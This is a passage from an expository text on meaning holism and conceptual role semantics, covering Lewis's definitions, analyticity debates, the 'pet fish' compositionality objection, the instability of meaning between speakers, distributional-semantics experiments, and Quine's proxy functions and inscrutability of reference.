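4. Define each word as standing for whatever takes the place of its variable.

In the toy theory of litholite, the expressions that need definitions are "contains loosely bound sulfur" and "gives off hydrogen sulfide". After step 2 the theory becomes a description of two unknown properties, *X* and *Y*: litholite has *X*, anything with *X* comes to have *Y* when heated above 180°C, and anything with *Y* smells of rotten eggs. We can then define "contains loosely bound sulfur" as having the first property in the one pair that fits this description, and "gives off hydrogen sulfide" as having the second. Neither definition uses the other expression, but the two still depend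 on each other, because a change to any sentence of the theory changes both.

The same method applies to minds. One describes how beliefs, desires and other states interact with each other, with stimulation and with behaviour, then defines each state by its place in the whole pattern.

The method doesn't quite work for the toy theory, because the description doesn't pick out a single pair of properties. Let *X* be the property of being litholite and *Y* the property of smelling of rotten eggs. If heated litholite really does smell of rotten eggs, this pair fits the description, although it has nothing to do with chemistry. A fuller theory would exclude this pair by adding, for example, that some things smell of rotten eggs without giving off hydrogen sulfide, but other unwanted pairs might remain.

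Chalmers thinks that this kind of problem defeats any theory that explains *all* content by inference, because one can often reassign the contents of many thoughts without disturbing any inference. He proposes a theory with two tiers. Something other than inference, such as causation or conscious experience, determines the contents of perception, and inference builds the rest on top of them. Lewis's method likewise needs words that people already understand, such as "litholite" and "smells" in the example. (Lewis didn't require these to be words for observable things.)

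Another difficulty is that if a theory is slightly wrong, nothing may fit its description exactly. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* explains Lewis's solution, which is to require only that something fit *most* of the description. For example, if three inferences *A*, *B* and *C* define the word "if", then "if" stands for whatever satisfies at least two of them. This looser requirement makes it more likely that several candidates will fit.

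### If some inferences, why not all?

Quine argued that there is no principled distinction between truths of meaning and matters of fact, although nearly everyone would say that inferring "It's an animal" from "It's a tiger" has more to do with the meaning of "tiger" than inferring "It's dangerous" does. Philosophers have built an argument for meaning holism on Quine's claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument's general form.

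1. Some of a word's inferential connections are part of its meaning.
2. If some of them are, all of them are.
3. So all of them are.

Theories of the mind that define each state by its causes and effects lead to a similar result. Block gives the example of two people in pain, one of whom says "damn" and the other "darn". The choice of word can matter to a person, so a complete theory of the mind has to include it. The two people's pains then have different effects, and so do their desires to avoid pain, their beliefs about how to avoid it, and so on. If every effect counts, they share no mental states.

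The argument is fallacious as it stands. Block says that there is no principled point at which a man who is losing his hair becomes bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Still, we know that baldness depends on how much hair a man has and where. Someone who denies step 2 needs to say what meaning depends on. Otherwise she has only shown that a boundary is possible.

Atomists such as Fodor deny step 1, because they think a causal connection with squirrels is enough to give "squirrel" its meaning. This is harder to believe about "unless" or "quickly", since it is not clear what would cause people to use those words in isolation.

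### Attempts to stop at a few inferences

Molecularists deny step 2. Dummett held that the meaning of a sentence depends on a limited part of the language, and that this dependence should run mostly in one direction, from simpler expressions to more complex ones. "Kill" plausibly depends on "die" in this way, because people can understand "die" before they understand "kill".

The logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" to show why it matters which inferences are allowed to confer meaning. The word has two rules. From any sentence *p* you may infer "*p* tonk *q*", and from "*p* tonk *q*" you may infer *q*. Someone who accepts "Grass is green" can then infer "Grass is green tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that "The moon is made of cheese". Nuel Belnap replied that rules give a new word a meaning only if they don't allow new conclusions in the old vocabulary. Dummett adopted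 a similar requirement. A strong holist can't easily use this reply, because on her view adding "tonk" changes the meanings of all the old words, which leaves no fixed old meanings for the new rules to conflict with.

Michael Devitt, an Australian philosopher, defended molecularism by separating the claim that some inferences make up a word's meaning from the claim that people can know some truths independently of experience. Quine's critics and followers tend to conflate the two. Quine gave good reasons to doubt the second claim, but molecularists don't need it. On Devitt's view, which inferences make up the meaning of "tiger" can be an empirical question, just as what makes an animal a tiger can be.

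Others have proposed tests that pick out the important inferences without using the word "analytic". Christopher Peacocke chose the inferences that people find compelling without needing any further reason. Paul Horwich chose the basic regularity in the use of a word that explains all its other uses. Horwich's test gives molecularists a basis for saying which inferences matter, much as the amount of hair on a person's head is a basis for saying whether they are bald. However, the regularity is hard to find for a word like "tiger".

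The revival of analyticity itself began in earnest in the 1990s. Paul Boghossian argued that people who reject analyticity seem to be committed to rejecting facts about meaning too. "All bachelors are unmarried men" becomes a logical truth if we replace "bachelors" with its synonym "unmarried men". So if there is no fact about whether the sentence is analytic, there is no fact about whether the two expressions are synonymous. The argument has force against people who believe in meanings but reject analyticity, such as the holists whose argument starts from step 1. It has much less force against Quine, who was ready to accept that there are no facts about meaning.

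Boghossian rejected the idea that meaning alone makes some sentences true, but argued that understanding a sentence can be enough to justify believing it. For example, we might give "and" its meaning by deciding that certain inferences with it are to be valid. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson answered that people can understand a word while rejecting the inferences that supposedly fix its meaning. One of his examples is "Boche", an insulting word for Germans. Its users infer from "He is German" to "He is Boche", and from that to "He is cruel". People who refuse to make these inferences still understand the word.

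Chalmers has another way to separate the beliefs that contribute to a word's meaning from those that don't. He follows Carnap's suggestion that we find out what someone means by "horse" by describing possible cases to her and asking whether each contains a horse. "Knowledge" is notoriously hard to define, but people who hear a detailed enough story can usually say whether its hero knows something or only has a lucky true belief. For Chalmers, a word's meaning depends on how a person would judge such cases when they are described in more basic terms. Her opinions about which cases are actual, such as whether there are any horses in Boston, needn't matter. This excludes many beliefs from a word's meaning, but it needs a stock of basic terms with meanings of their own, and it must idealise away the mistakes she would make.

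Gillian Russell's *Truth in Virtue of Meaning* (2008) revived the older idea that Boghossian had dropped. She thought that a sentence is analytic if the rules that determine what its words refer to guarantee that it is true. "I am here now" is true whenever somebody says it in the ordinary way, because of how "I", "here" and "now" work, although the speaker might have been elsewhere. On this account, an analytic truth doesn't have to be necessary. It is less clear that the account helps with "tiger", since the rule that determines what the word refers to may not mention animals.

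The attack on analyticity also creates a problem for holists. Block points out that if any inference that helps to fix a word's meaning is thereby analytic (true by virtue of meaning), and nothing is analytic, then no inferences fix meaning, and the holist's claim that they all do is false. He responds that inferences fix only the internal factor of meaning, or narrow content. Narrow content by itself is neither true nor false, so it can't be true by virtue of meaning.

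### Pet fish and brown cows

People understand sentences they have never heard before, and anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". The usual explanation is that language is *compositional*, which means that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. Fodor and Lepore argue in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* that inferential roles don't combine in this way.

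Their best-known example is "pet fish". Most people would infer from "It's a pet fish" that it weighs less than three ounces, but not from "It's a pet", since many pets are dogs, or from "It's a fish", since many fish are large. The inference comes from what people know about pet fish.

Fodor and Lepore use brown cows to show that Field's probabilities don't combine either. The probabilities that a cow is dangerous and that a brown thing is dangerous don't determine the probability that a brown cow is. Suppose there are 1,000 cows, 1,000 brown things and only ten brown cows. Ann thinks that nine of the brown cows are dangerous and that all the other cows and brown things are harmless. She gives a cow a 0.009 probability of being dangerous, a brown thing 0.009 and a brown cow 0.9. Bob thinks that only nine white cows and nine brown bears are dangerous. His probabilities for cows and for brown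 things match Ann's, but his probability for brown cows is zero.

Fodor and Lepore conclude that three popular claims can't all be true: that meaning is inferential role, that language is compositional, and that there is no analytic/synthetic distinction. They grant that analytic inferences are compositional. For example, "brown cow" licenses the inference to "animal" because "cow" does. A philosopher who identifies meaning with analytic inferences alone therefore has no problem with "pet fish", but she has to accept the distinction that Quine attacked. Compositionality by itself supports only part of that distinction. It can explain why the inference from "brown cow" to "brown" is special, because "brown" is part of the phrase, but the inference to "animal" needs some other explanation, since "animal" is not part of it.

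Block defended holism in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (1993) by arguing that holistic roles are compositional. If every inference counts towards a word's meaning, then the role of "pet" includes the inference "If it's a fish, it weighs less than three ounces", so the roles of "pet" and "fish" together determine the role of "pet fish". Anyone who excludes that inference from the role of "pet" has already assumed that some inferences don't count, which is what the holist denies. Boghossian, in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?* (1993), agreed that holistic roles are compositional, though he thought holism had many other problems.

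The reply defeats the objection as Fodor and Lepore state it. But compositionality was supposed to explain how someone who knows "pet" and "fish" can work out "pet fish" on first hearing it. If knowing the full role of "pet" already includes knowing how it combines with "fish", the explanation is circular. Block accepts that his construction satisfies the compositionality requirement trivially and isn't an account of how people learn or understand language.

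Brandom replaced compositionality with a weaker condition. In a system he published in 2008, the meanings of sentences at one level of complexity depend on the meanings of *all* the sentences at the level below, including ones that aren't parts of them. For example, to find out what is incompatible with "It is not raining", we list everything incompatible with "It is raining". A claim is incompatible with "It is not raining" if it is incompatible with every item on that list. We therefore need to know the meanings of many simpler sentences besides "It is raining", but someone who knows those can work out "not" sentences of any length. The system explains how finite creatures can understand endlessly many sentences, provided they already understand a great many simple ones.

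Reference combines much more easily than conceptual role, since a pet fish is something that is both a pet and a fish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, linguists and philosophers who connect words directly with things have made noticeably more progress in working out the meanings of complex sentences than those who start from inferences. A two-factor theorist can use their results for the external factor. But she still has to explain how the internal factor of a new sentence, its conceptual role, depends on its words, so she faces the "pet fish" problem again.

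## Whether people with different beliefs can mean the same thing

Peter believes that elephants are afraid of mice. Mary doesn't, though she agrees with him about nearly everything else, including that elephants are big animals. The philosopher Henry Jackman uses this pair in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis* (1999) to set out the most common objection to meaning holism.

1. What a person means by a word depends on all the beliefs she would express with it.
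2. Any difference in those beliefs makes a difference to what she means.
3. Beliefs link words together, so a change in what she means by one word changes what she means by all the others.

If all this is true, Peter and Mary mean different things by "elephant", and so by "mouse", "afraid" and eventually unrelated words like "Tuesday". Any two people who disagree about anything would mean different things by every word they use. Jackman calls the second step the *instability thesis*, because people's beliefs change all the time and, on this view, their meanings change too. Theories that identify a word's meaning with its whole conceptual role seem to imply all three steps.

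### If every belief counts

Peter and Mary seem to disagree about whether elephants are afraid of mice. But if the objection is right, there is no single claim that he accepts and she rejects. They mean different things by "Elephants are afraid of mice," so he could be right to accept the sentence and she could be right to reject it. Even if both accept the sentence "Elephants are big animals," they don't agree, because they mean different things by that sentence too.

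Suppose Peter believes that elephants are afraid of mice, then sees an elephant ignore a mouse and changes his mind. If meaning holism is true, his word "elephant" has changed its meaning, so the claim he now rejects is different from the one he used to believe.

Holism also makes reasoning peculiar. Before his change of mind, Peter might have reasoned that because elephants are afraid of mice and there are mice in the barn, the elephant won't go into the barn. If the conclusion was new to him, accepting it changed what he meant by "elephant". The word then meant one thing in his premises and another in his conclusion, which makes the argument invalid. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the argument would be valid if he went through it again, but by then he would already believe the conclusion.

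Mary can't tell Peter anything new, because he would understand her exactly only if he already believed everything she believes. (Dummett made a similar complaint about learning a language.)

Fodor and Lepore also argue that holism would rule out psychological laws about what people think. For example, "People who believe that an elephant is charging at them try to get out of its way" would not generalise across people, because no two people would ever have that belief. Block replies that a law can cover all contents without naming any, as in "For any action and any goal, someone who wants the goal and believes that the action is required for it will try to perform the action." The same goal has to appear in one person's desire and belief, but two people never need to share a goal. Block thinks a law about charging elephants would be like a law of physics about large slippery rocks on mountain-tops.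 Such rocks damage cars on the roads below, but physics has no law about them.

Block's reply works for very abstract laws. But much of psychology concerns particular contents, such as the fear of spiders, and Block concedes that any particular holistic state will be rare and brief. He compares such states with the total state of a computer, including every memory cell, which hardly ever recurs. People still explain what computers do, partly with rough accounts that aren't laws, and he expects psychologists to do the same.

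Finally, the view is very hard to believe. Someone who learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo doesn't seem to have changed what she means by "elephant".

Hardly anyone simply accepts these consequences. Block says that Quine, Davidson and Putnam objected to the question itself, because they rejected the distinction between disagreeing with someone and changing the subject. On their view, nothing settles whether Peter and Mary disagree about elephants or just use the word "elephant" a little differently. This fits Quine's claim that most sentences have no meanings of their own, but it is awkward for anyone who wants a positive theory of what words mean.

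### Similar meanings

Harman and Block suggested asking how similar two people's meanings are, instead of whether they are the same. Peter and Mary mean slightly different things by "elephant", but the difference is too small to stop them from understanding each other.

Block defends talking about similar meanings instead of identical ones by comparing similarity of meaning with degrees of belief. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of each of a hundred unrelated claims should be only about 37 per cent sure that all of them are true. If we could say only that she believes or disbelieves a claim, she would seem to contradict herself, because she would believe each claim but disbelieve that all of them are true. Block thinks "same meaning" and "different meaning" are crude in the same way, though he admits that nobody has specified the respects in which meanings are similar.

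For some words, similar beliefs won't explain how people can mean the same thing. Someone who has never been to Omaha may have hardly any beliefs about it in common with someone who grew up there.

Fodor and Lepore have a more basic objection. The holist says that Peter and Mary mean similar things because they share most of their beliefs about elephants. But to count Peter's belief that elephants are big animals as one that Mary shares, we have to assume that they mean the same thing by "elephant", "big" and "animal", which the holist has just denied. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore also imagine one person who thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and another who has never heard of Guadalajara. They see no principled way to say how much this difference affects the similarity of the two people's concepts of Nebraska.

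They also argue that similarity would be of little use even if somebody defined it. If Nixon is in a coma on his deathbed, his state is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is still false. A landscape with a tiger in it can look much like one without, but the difference matters to anyone standing there. These examples are good objections to a theory that makes all meanings approximate. A holist can avoid them by saying that each speaker's words have exact meanings at any given moment, and by using similarity only to compare one speaker with another, so the charge of circularity is the more serious problem.

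### Similarity measured by counting words

One way to avoid the circle is to measure similarity without mentioning beliefs. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, do this with statistics about written text. They rely on the *distributional hypothesis*, proposed by linguists in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same other words. Large language models use much more elaborate versions of this idea.

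The simplest model counts how often each word occurs near each other word. This is their toy example.

| Nearby word | "dog" | "cat" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "paws" | 50 | 48 | 0 |
| "bark" | 77 | 4 | 10 |
| "wing" | 3 | 2 | 47 |

Each column of numbers is a *vector*, which we can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each row. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if the words have no neighbours in common. For "dog" and "cat" it is

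(50 × 48 + 77 × 4 + 3 × 2) ÷ (√(50² + 77² + 3²) × √(48² + 4² + 2²)) ≈ 0.61.

For "bird" and "cat" it is only about 0.06.

These models are holistic, because a word's vector depends on all the words around it. Any new text changes some of the numbers, so the models can be used to measure instability. Grindrod and colleagues distinguish *absolute* instability, which is change in a word's position in the space, from *differential* instability, which is change in its distances from other words. Rotating the whole space would change every word's position but none of the distances. Grindrod and colleagues argue that only differential instability could interfere with communication, and they look for it by listing each word's nearest neighbours before and after adding text.

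The first model counted words in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long but uses only 5,317 different words. A second version added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words. The larger test used Word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word by predicting missing words. One model was trained on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, and another on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added about 21 million words.

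| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Nearest neighbours that stayed on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "glass" (novel) | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| "know" (novel) | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| "atomism" (Wikipedia) | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |
| "can" (Wikipedia) | very many | very many | 10 of 10, with the last two swapped |

Stein's "glass" was close to "chandeliers" and "prisms". After the Hemingway story, which takes place in a café, it was close to "saucer" and "waiter". Grindrod and colleagues conclude that words resist change if people use them often and consistently, and that a word like "glass" changes when it should.

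Every similarity score for "know" still changed a little. For example, its similarity to "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284. So if we count every difference in distance as a difference in meaning, any new text changes the meanings in these models, though the experiment shows that the changes are usually tiny.

The measurements also call for caution because word2vec starts from random settings, so training it twice on the same text gives different results. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge this variation, and some of the change in "atomism" could be chance. Their simpler model also doesn't separate the two senses of "glass", the drinking vessel and the material.

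The models are imperfect stand-ins for Peter and Mary. In each test the second model learned from everything the first had learned from, plus something extra, whereas two people have heard largely different conversations. Training two models on separate collections of speech would be more informative. The models also barely reflect the kind of difference that raised the problem. "Elephants are afraid of mice" and "Elephants aren't afraid of mice" put almost the same words next to each other, so they have almost the same effect on the counts. If meaning is inferential role, they should have very different effects.

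The experiment does help with Fodor and Lepore's charge of circularity. One can compare two models by matching words by their spelling, without assuming that the words mean the same thing. Paul Churchland had earlier proposed representing concepts as points in a space. Fodor and Lepore objected that the dimensions would need meanings of their own and that spaces with different dimensions couldn't be compared. In the experiment, the dimensions are only counts or the products of training, and one can compare lists of neighbours across any two spaces.

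Even so, someone has to specify how similar two people's meanings must be for them to communicate. Grindrod and colleagues offer two answers. The first is that communication succeeds to a greater or lesser degree, and people notice a failure only when it has consequences, as when a guest says he likes peas and his host serves marrowfat peas, which he hates. The second is that researchers could find the threshold by observing when people complain that they have misunderstood each other. Both answers seem reasonable for the peas example, but they are less satisfying for Peter and Mary, who want to know which of them is right. For that, there must be a claim that one of them accepts and the other rejects.

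### Meanings that depend on the occasion

The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami distinguishes between the *aggregate* content of a person's word, which includes all the beliefs they associate with it, and its *local* content, which includes only the few that matter on a particular occasion. If a zookeeper shouts that an elephant has escaped, Peter and Mary need to know that elephants are big and can run people over, but what they think about mice is irrelevant. Their local contents can therefore be identical, although their aggregate contents never are. Bilgrami holds that communication and psychological explanation need only local contents.

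This works less well when they are arguing about mice, because the disputed belief is then what matters, and their local contents seem to differ. Bilgrami could leave that belief out and count only what both of them accept. But Peter's opinion may explain what he does, such as setting mousetraps around the elephant house. The local content would then be the wrong one for explaining his behaviour, and local contents were meant partly to explain behaviour.

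The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficulty for Bilgrami's account. Suppose somebody asks two people to name a product that comes from only one kind of plant, and both believe that all sugar comes from sugarcane. They share this belief and it is relevant to the question, so on the account it helps to fix what "sugar" means. "Sugar" would then have to be a correct answer, though much of the world's sugar comes from beet.

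Bilgrami's idea may be more useful as an addition to the similarity reply. Two people's beliefs about Omaha may have little in common overall, but the ones that matter for buying a plane ticket there are probably much the same.

### Meanings that belong to a community

Perhaps a word's meaning depends on the community's beliefs, not each speaker's. Peter and Mary both speak English, so "elephant" means the same for both, even if they have different beliefs about mice. A defender of this view has to say who belongs to the community, and whether the majority or the experts decide. Meanings would also still change as the community's beliefs change. If the experts decide, then whenever zoologists learn something new about elephants, "elephant" changes its meaning for everyone, and so does every word connected with it.

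Brandom's theory deals with this better because it ties meaning to the inferences that people *ought* to make. Peter and Mary should infer the same things from "That's an elephant", and what they should infer doesn't change whenever zoologists change their minds. But if every inference that leads from truths to truths counts, meanings still change with the facts. When gold is cheaper than platinum, it is correct to infer "It's worth less per ounce than platinum" from "It's gold". If gold becomes more expensive than platinum, the inference stops being correct, but "gold" doesn't seem to change its meaning. Defenders of the view therefore tend to count only inferences that would still hold if circumstances were different. They then need to distinguish inferences that matter to meaning from those that don't, which looks like a step towards molecularism.

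Prien's *Robert Brandoms Inferentialismus und das Problem der Kommunikation* points out that Brandom conceded his theory has a problem with communication. One reason is that speakers have committed themselves to different claims, so the same sentence has different consequences for each of them. In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges* (2007), Brandom replied that people can understand each other without sharing a meaning. One person understands another's remark if she can work out what follows from it given his beliefs and given her own, and can move between the two.

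Suppose Peter says "There's an elephant in the barn." Without adopting his view of elephants, Mary can work out that he expects the mice in the barn to frighten it and that she doesn't.

This plausibly describes what people do in conversation. But Mary has to know what Peter believes, and it isn't clear how she can if they mean different things by every word. She can say, in her own words, that Peter believes something *about elephants*, but then she relies on the two of them talking about the same animals, which their inferences alone don't guarantee. Whiting's *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription* examines this part of Brandom's theory, in which people describe each other's beliefs by saying what the beliefs are about.

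### Depending on every belief without changing with each one

All these replies, except the appeals to the community and to correct inference, accept the instability thesis and try to make it less troubling. Jackman rejects it, arguing that holists can treat meaning as a *many-to-one* function of beliefs, so that different sets of beliefs can yield the same meaning. An election result similarly depends on every vote, but changing one vote need not change the result.

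One function of this kind comes from Davidson, who adopted what N. L. Wilson had called the Principle of Charity. Very roughly, a speaker's words refer to the things that would make her beliefs true as far as possible. Jackman adds that deeply held beliefs count for more than casual ones. Suppose that "elephant" as Peter uses it could refer either to elephants or to rhinos. Suppose also that rhinos are afraid of mice and elephants aren't, and that Peter once mistook a rhino for an elephant in the fog.

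| What Peter accepts | Weight | True if "elephant" refers to elephants? | True if it refers to rhinos? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Elephants are big animals" | 2 | yes | yes |
| "Elephants have trunks" | 3 | yes | no |
| "That's an elephant" (the rhino in the fog) | 1 | no | yes |
| "Elephants are afraid of mice" | 1 | no | yes |
| **Total weight of true beliefs** | | **5** | **4** |

Elephants win by 5 to 4. The weights matter here, because if we simply counted true beliefs, rhinos would win by 3 to 2.

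Mary has never mistaken a rhino for an elephant, and she accepts "Elephants aren't afraid of mice" with a weight of 1. Her totals are 6 for elephants and 2 for rhinos. Peter and Mary have different beliefs, but they both use "elephant" to refer to the same animals, so he accepts and she rejects the same claim about elephants and mice. If Peter changes his mind about the mice, his totals become 6 and 3. His word still refers to elephants, and he now rejects the claim he used to accept.

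Peter's belief about mice still counts toward what he means. Elephants lead by one point while he holds it and by three after he changes his mind. Two more false beliefs about elephants, each with a weight of 1 and true of rhinos, would put rhinos ahead by 6 to 5. That may seem a reason to distrust the principle, since a man with a few more mistaken beliefs about elephants would surely still be talking about elephants. Jackman answers that people have deep beliefs they rarely state, such as the belief that they mean by "lizard" what zoologists mean. If we gave Peter a similar belief about "elephant" with a large weight, a few mistakes wouldn't change what he means.

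The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* describe someone who thinks his favourite coffee mug is in the kitchen and then finds out it is in the study. The set of things that makes most of his beliefs about mugs true is still the set of mugs.

This removes the absurd consequences, provided that meaning is reference. But two names for the same thing can differ in meaning, as "table salt" and "sodium chloride" seem to. Bilgrami (1998), in *Reference and Naturalism*, uses a puzzle of Kripke's to argue this point against Fodor. Pierre grows up in Paris and learns to say "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English by living there, and comes to say "London is not pretty", without realising that this is the city he heard about as a child. If "London" and "Londres" mean the same because they refer to the same city, Pierre believes a plain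 contradiction. But he is perfectly logical and only lacks a piece of information.

The puzzle also applies to Jackman's version of holism. He allows that a theory may need to include people's *conceptions* of things as well as the things themselves. Conceptions change whenever beliefs change, but the holist can say when they are similar. Peter's and Mary's conceptions of elephants are similar to the extent that they contain beliefs that are true in the same circumstances. Since what their words refer to is already fixed, this account of similarity isn't circular, as the earlier one was. Two-factor theorists can say something similar, but in their theories a word's conceptual role doesn't determine what the word refers to, whereas in Jackman's the beliefs that make up the conception also determine the reference.

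Jackman's reply is not open to conceptual role theorists who identify a word's meaning with its whole conceptual role, because on their view two different roles cannot give a word the same meaning. A philosopher who adopts the reply still holds that the web determines what a word means, but gives up the idea that the word's meaning *is* its place in the web.

Jackman also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on meaning holism, which he revised in October 2026. He uses "meaning holism" there only for the strong form of the view, so his own position would count as *metasemantic* holism, a view about what determines meanings that doesn't imply they all change together. The revised entry also lists theories based on patterns of word use, like the one Grindrod and colleagues tested, among the views that lead to meaning holism. Jackman concludes that every reply to the instability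 objection has problems, but that the replies may work better together, and that atomists and molecularists may have problems just as serious. Estrela's *Holismo semântico moderado* (2026) combines two of the replies by treating meaning as a function of a speaker's beliefs and the context.

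## What fixes the reference of words

Peter and Mary can disagree about whether elephants are afraid of mice because they both use "elephant" to refer to the same animals. Jackman's answer to the instability objection depends on this shared reference, but it is not obvious what connects the word with the animals. Quine concluded that nothing at the edge of the web, where people accept or reject whole sentences, determines what the individual words refer to.

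### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbithood

In Quine (1960), *Word and Object*, the linguist who is translating an unknown language hears its speakers say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. As an observation sentence, it translates well as "There's a rabbit". But she still doesn't know what the *word* "gavagai" refers to. It might refer to any of these:

- whole rabbits, which last for years
- rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life
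- undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on the rabbit
- the single scattered object that consists of all the world's rabbits
- rabbithood, a property that turns up wherever there is a rabbit

Pointing doesn't settle what a word refers to, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage, some rabbit parts, a bit of the scattered object made up of all rabbits, and a place where rabbithood is present.

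The linguist could point at a rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" The answer should be yes if gavagais are rabbits and no if they are rabbit parts. But she first has to know which expression in the language means "the same as". If the expression she uses really means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker for whom gavagais are rabbit parts will also answer yes. She can test her translation of that expression only by hearing it used with other words and with the language's plurals, articles and numerals, and her translations of those are open to the same doubts.

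In practice the translator will take the word to refer to rabbits, because she assumes, as she does when translating whole sentences, that the speakers are much like her.

The philosopher Gareth Evans replied to Quine in the 1970s that the way words combine can rule out some candidates for what a word refers to. Suppose the speakers see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts, they should accept "white gavagai", since the foot is white, but presumably they don't. A translator who prefers rabbit parts can say that their word for "white" means "part of a white animal" when it goes with "gavagai", but the word can't mean that when they talk about white clouds. Evans thought that translations like this explain the speakers' behavior less well than translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" does.

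That is a good reason to reject the interpretation on which the word refers to rabbit parts. Quine's other argument is harder to answer this way because it involves reinterpreting what all the words refer to at once.

### Changing what every word refers to

A *proxy function* is a rule that assigns each thing a proxy and never assigns two things the same one. Imagine a world that contains only a cat called Tabitha, a dog called Rex, a ball and a mat. Tabitha is sitting on the mat. Let Tabitha's proxy be Rex, Rex's proxy the ball, the ball's proxy the mat, and the mat's proxy Tabitha.

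In the ordinary scheme, words refer to their usual things. In the proxy scheme, each name refers to the proxy of its usual bearer, and each predicate is true of the proxies of the things it usually applies to.

| Words | Ordinary scheme | Proxy scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Tabitha" | Tabitha | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | the ball |
| "the ball" | the ball | the mat |
| "the mat" | the mat | Tabitha |
| "is a cat" | true of Tabitha | true of Rex |
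| "is an animal" | true of Tabitha and Rex | true of Rex and the ball |
| "is on" | true of Tabitha and the mat, in that order | true of Rex and Tabitha, in that order |

We can now compare the truth values of some sentences.

| Sentence | Ordinary scheme | Proxy scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Tabitha is a cat" | true | true, because "is a cat" is true of Rex |
| "Rex is a cat" | false | false, because "is a cat" isn't true of the ball |
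| "Tabitha is on the mat" | true | true, because "is on" is true of Rex and Tabitha |
| "The ball is on the mat" | false | false, because "is on" isn't true of the mat and Tabitha |
| "Every cat is an animal" | true | true, because "is an animal" is true of Rex |
| "Every animal is a cat" | false, because of Rex | false, because of the ball |

Every other sentence in these words keeps its truth value too. A simple sentence such as "Tabitha is a cat" is true if the thing named belongs to the group that the predicate is true of. The proxy scheme replaces the thing and the members of the group with their proxies. Since no two things share a proxy, the thing belongs to the old group exactly when its proxy belongs to the new one. Sentences built with "not", "and", "or" and "if" also keep their truth values, because these depend only on the truth values of their parts. Sentences with "every" and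 "some" keep theirs because each of the four things is the proxy of exactly one thing. For example, any exception to "Every animal is a cat" in one scheme corresponds to an exception in the other.

The two schemes also agree on which sentences are true when the facts change. Suppose Tabitha wanders off and Rex lies down on the mat. "Is on" is now true of Rex and the mat in the ordinary scheme, so it is true of the ball and Tabitha in the proxy scheme. "Rex is on the mat" becomes true in both schemes, and "Tabitha is on the mat" becomes false in both.

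A person who sees the cat on the mat assents to "There's a cat on the mat", and she dissents when she sees the mat empty. Her responses to this observation sentence stay the same when we switch schemes of reference, because we change only what we take the sentence's words to stand for. The same goes for "That's a cat", if we let "that" refer to the proxy of whatever she points at. As Quine put it, "The stimulation remains as rabbity as ever."

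The inferences also stay the same. Inferring "There's an animal on the mat" from "There's a cat on the mat" never leads from a truth to a falsehood in either scheme. So the whole web, including its internal connections and checkpoints, fits both schemes equally well. The checkpoints can't be used to choose between the schemes because they test only whole sentences.

In Quine's own example, each physical object's proxy is the rest of the universe, so "Tabitha" refers to the whole universe except the cat Tabitha. He also used a theorem of logic, due to Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem, to show that a suitably tidied theory with finitely many axioms remains true when we reinterpret it as being only about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. This method doesn't give each old object its own number, because some theories are about more things than there are whole numbers, but it still leaves the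 connections between sentences and stimulations unchanged.

Proxies also cause trouble for the Principle of Charity, which Jackman used to connect "elephant" with elephants. His comparison of elephants with rhinos kept the meanings of "big" and "trunk" fixed. If we instead replace the referents of all Peter's words with proxies, exactly the same beliefs come out true, so the principle gives us no reason to prefer the ordinary scheme to the proxy one.

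### Quine's acceptance of the result

Quine did not see this as a paradox to solve. He thought that objects matter to science only as "neutral nodes" in the structure that connects its sentences, and he illustrated their role with the sentence "A white cat is facing a dog and bristling." Someone could see something white, a cat, something facing a dog, and something bristling in one scene without any single animal being all four. To say that one thing has all these features, we need to speak of an object, but any object will do as long as we make the same substitution everywhere.

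Quine claimed that rabbits could be swapped for proxies, but he thought doing so in practice would be pointless. People learned to speak of physical bodies first because humans naturally find certain sights similar, and nobody could have invented science by starting with numbers in place of bodies.

In Quine's view, what a word refers to depends on which manual of translation we choose. When we say that "gavagai" refers to rabbits, we are choosing a manual that translates it as "rabbit". For our own language, we can choose the manual that translates every word as itself. Then "rabbit" refers to rabbits and "Boston" refers to Boston, and there is no further question about what they refer to.

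This is a consistent position for someone who denies that most sentences have meanings of their own. But "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" is true whatever "rabbit" refers to. If our word referred to proxies of rabbits, for example, the last word of the sentence would refer to them too. We can learn from the sentence how to talk about reference in our own language, but not what the connection between words and things is.

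In his thesis, *The Inscrutability of Reference*, Williams (2005) considers arguments that there is no fact about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. He regards them as a problem for particular theories of meaning, such as the view that the best overall interpretation of a language fixes what its words mean. If so, the proxy argument may be a reason to look for facts about reference outside the web of belief.

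### Two kinds of water and a stolen proof

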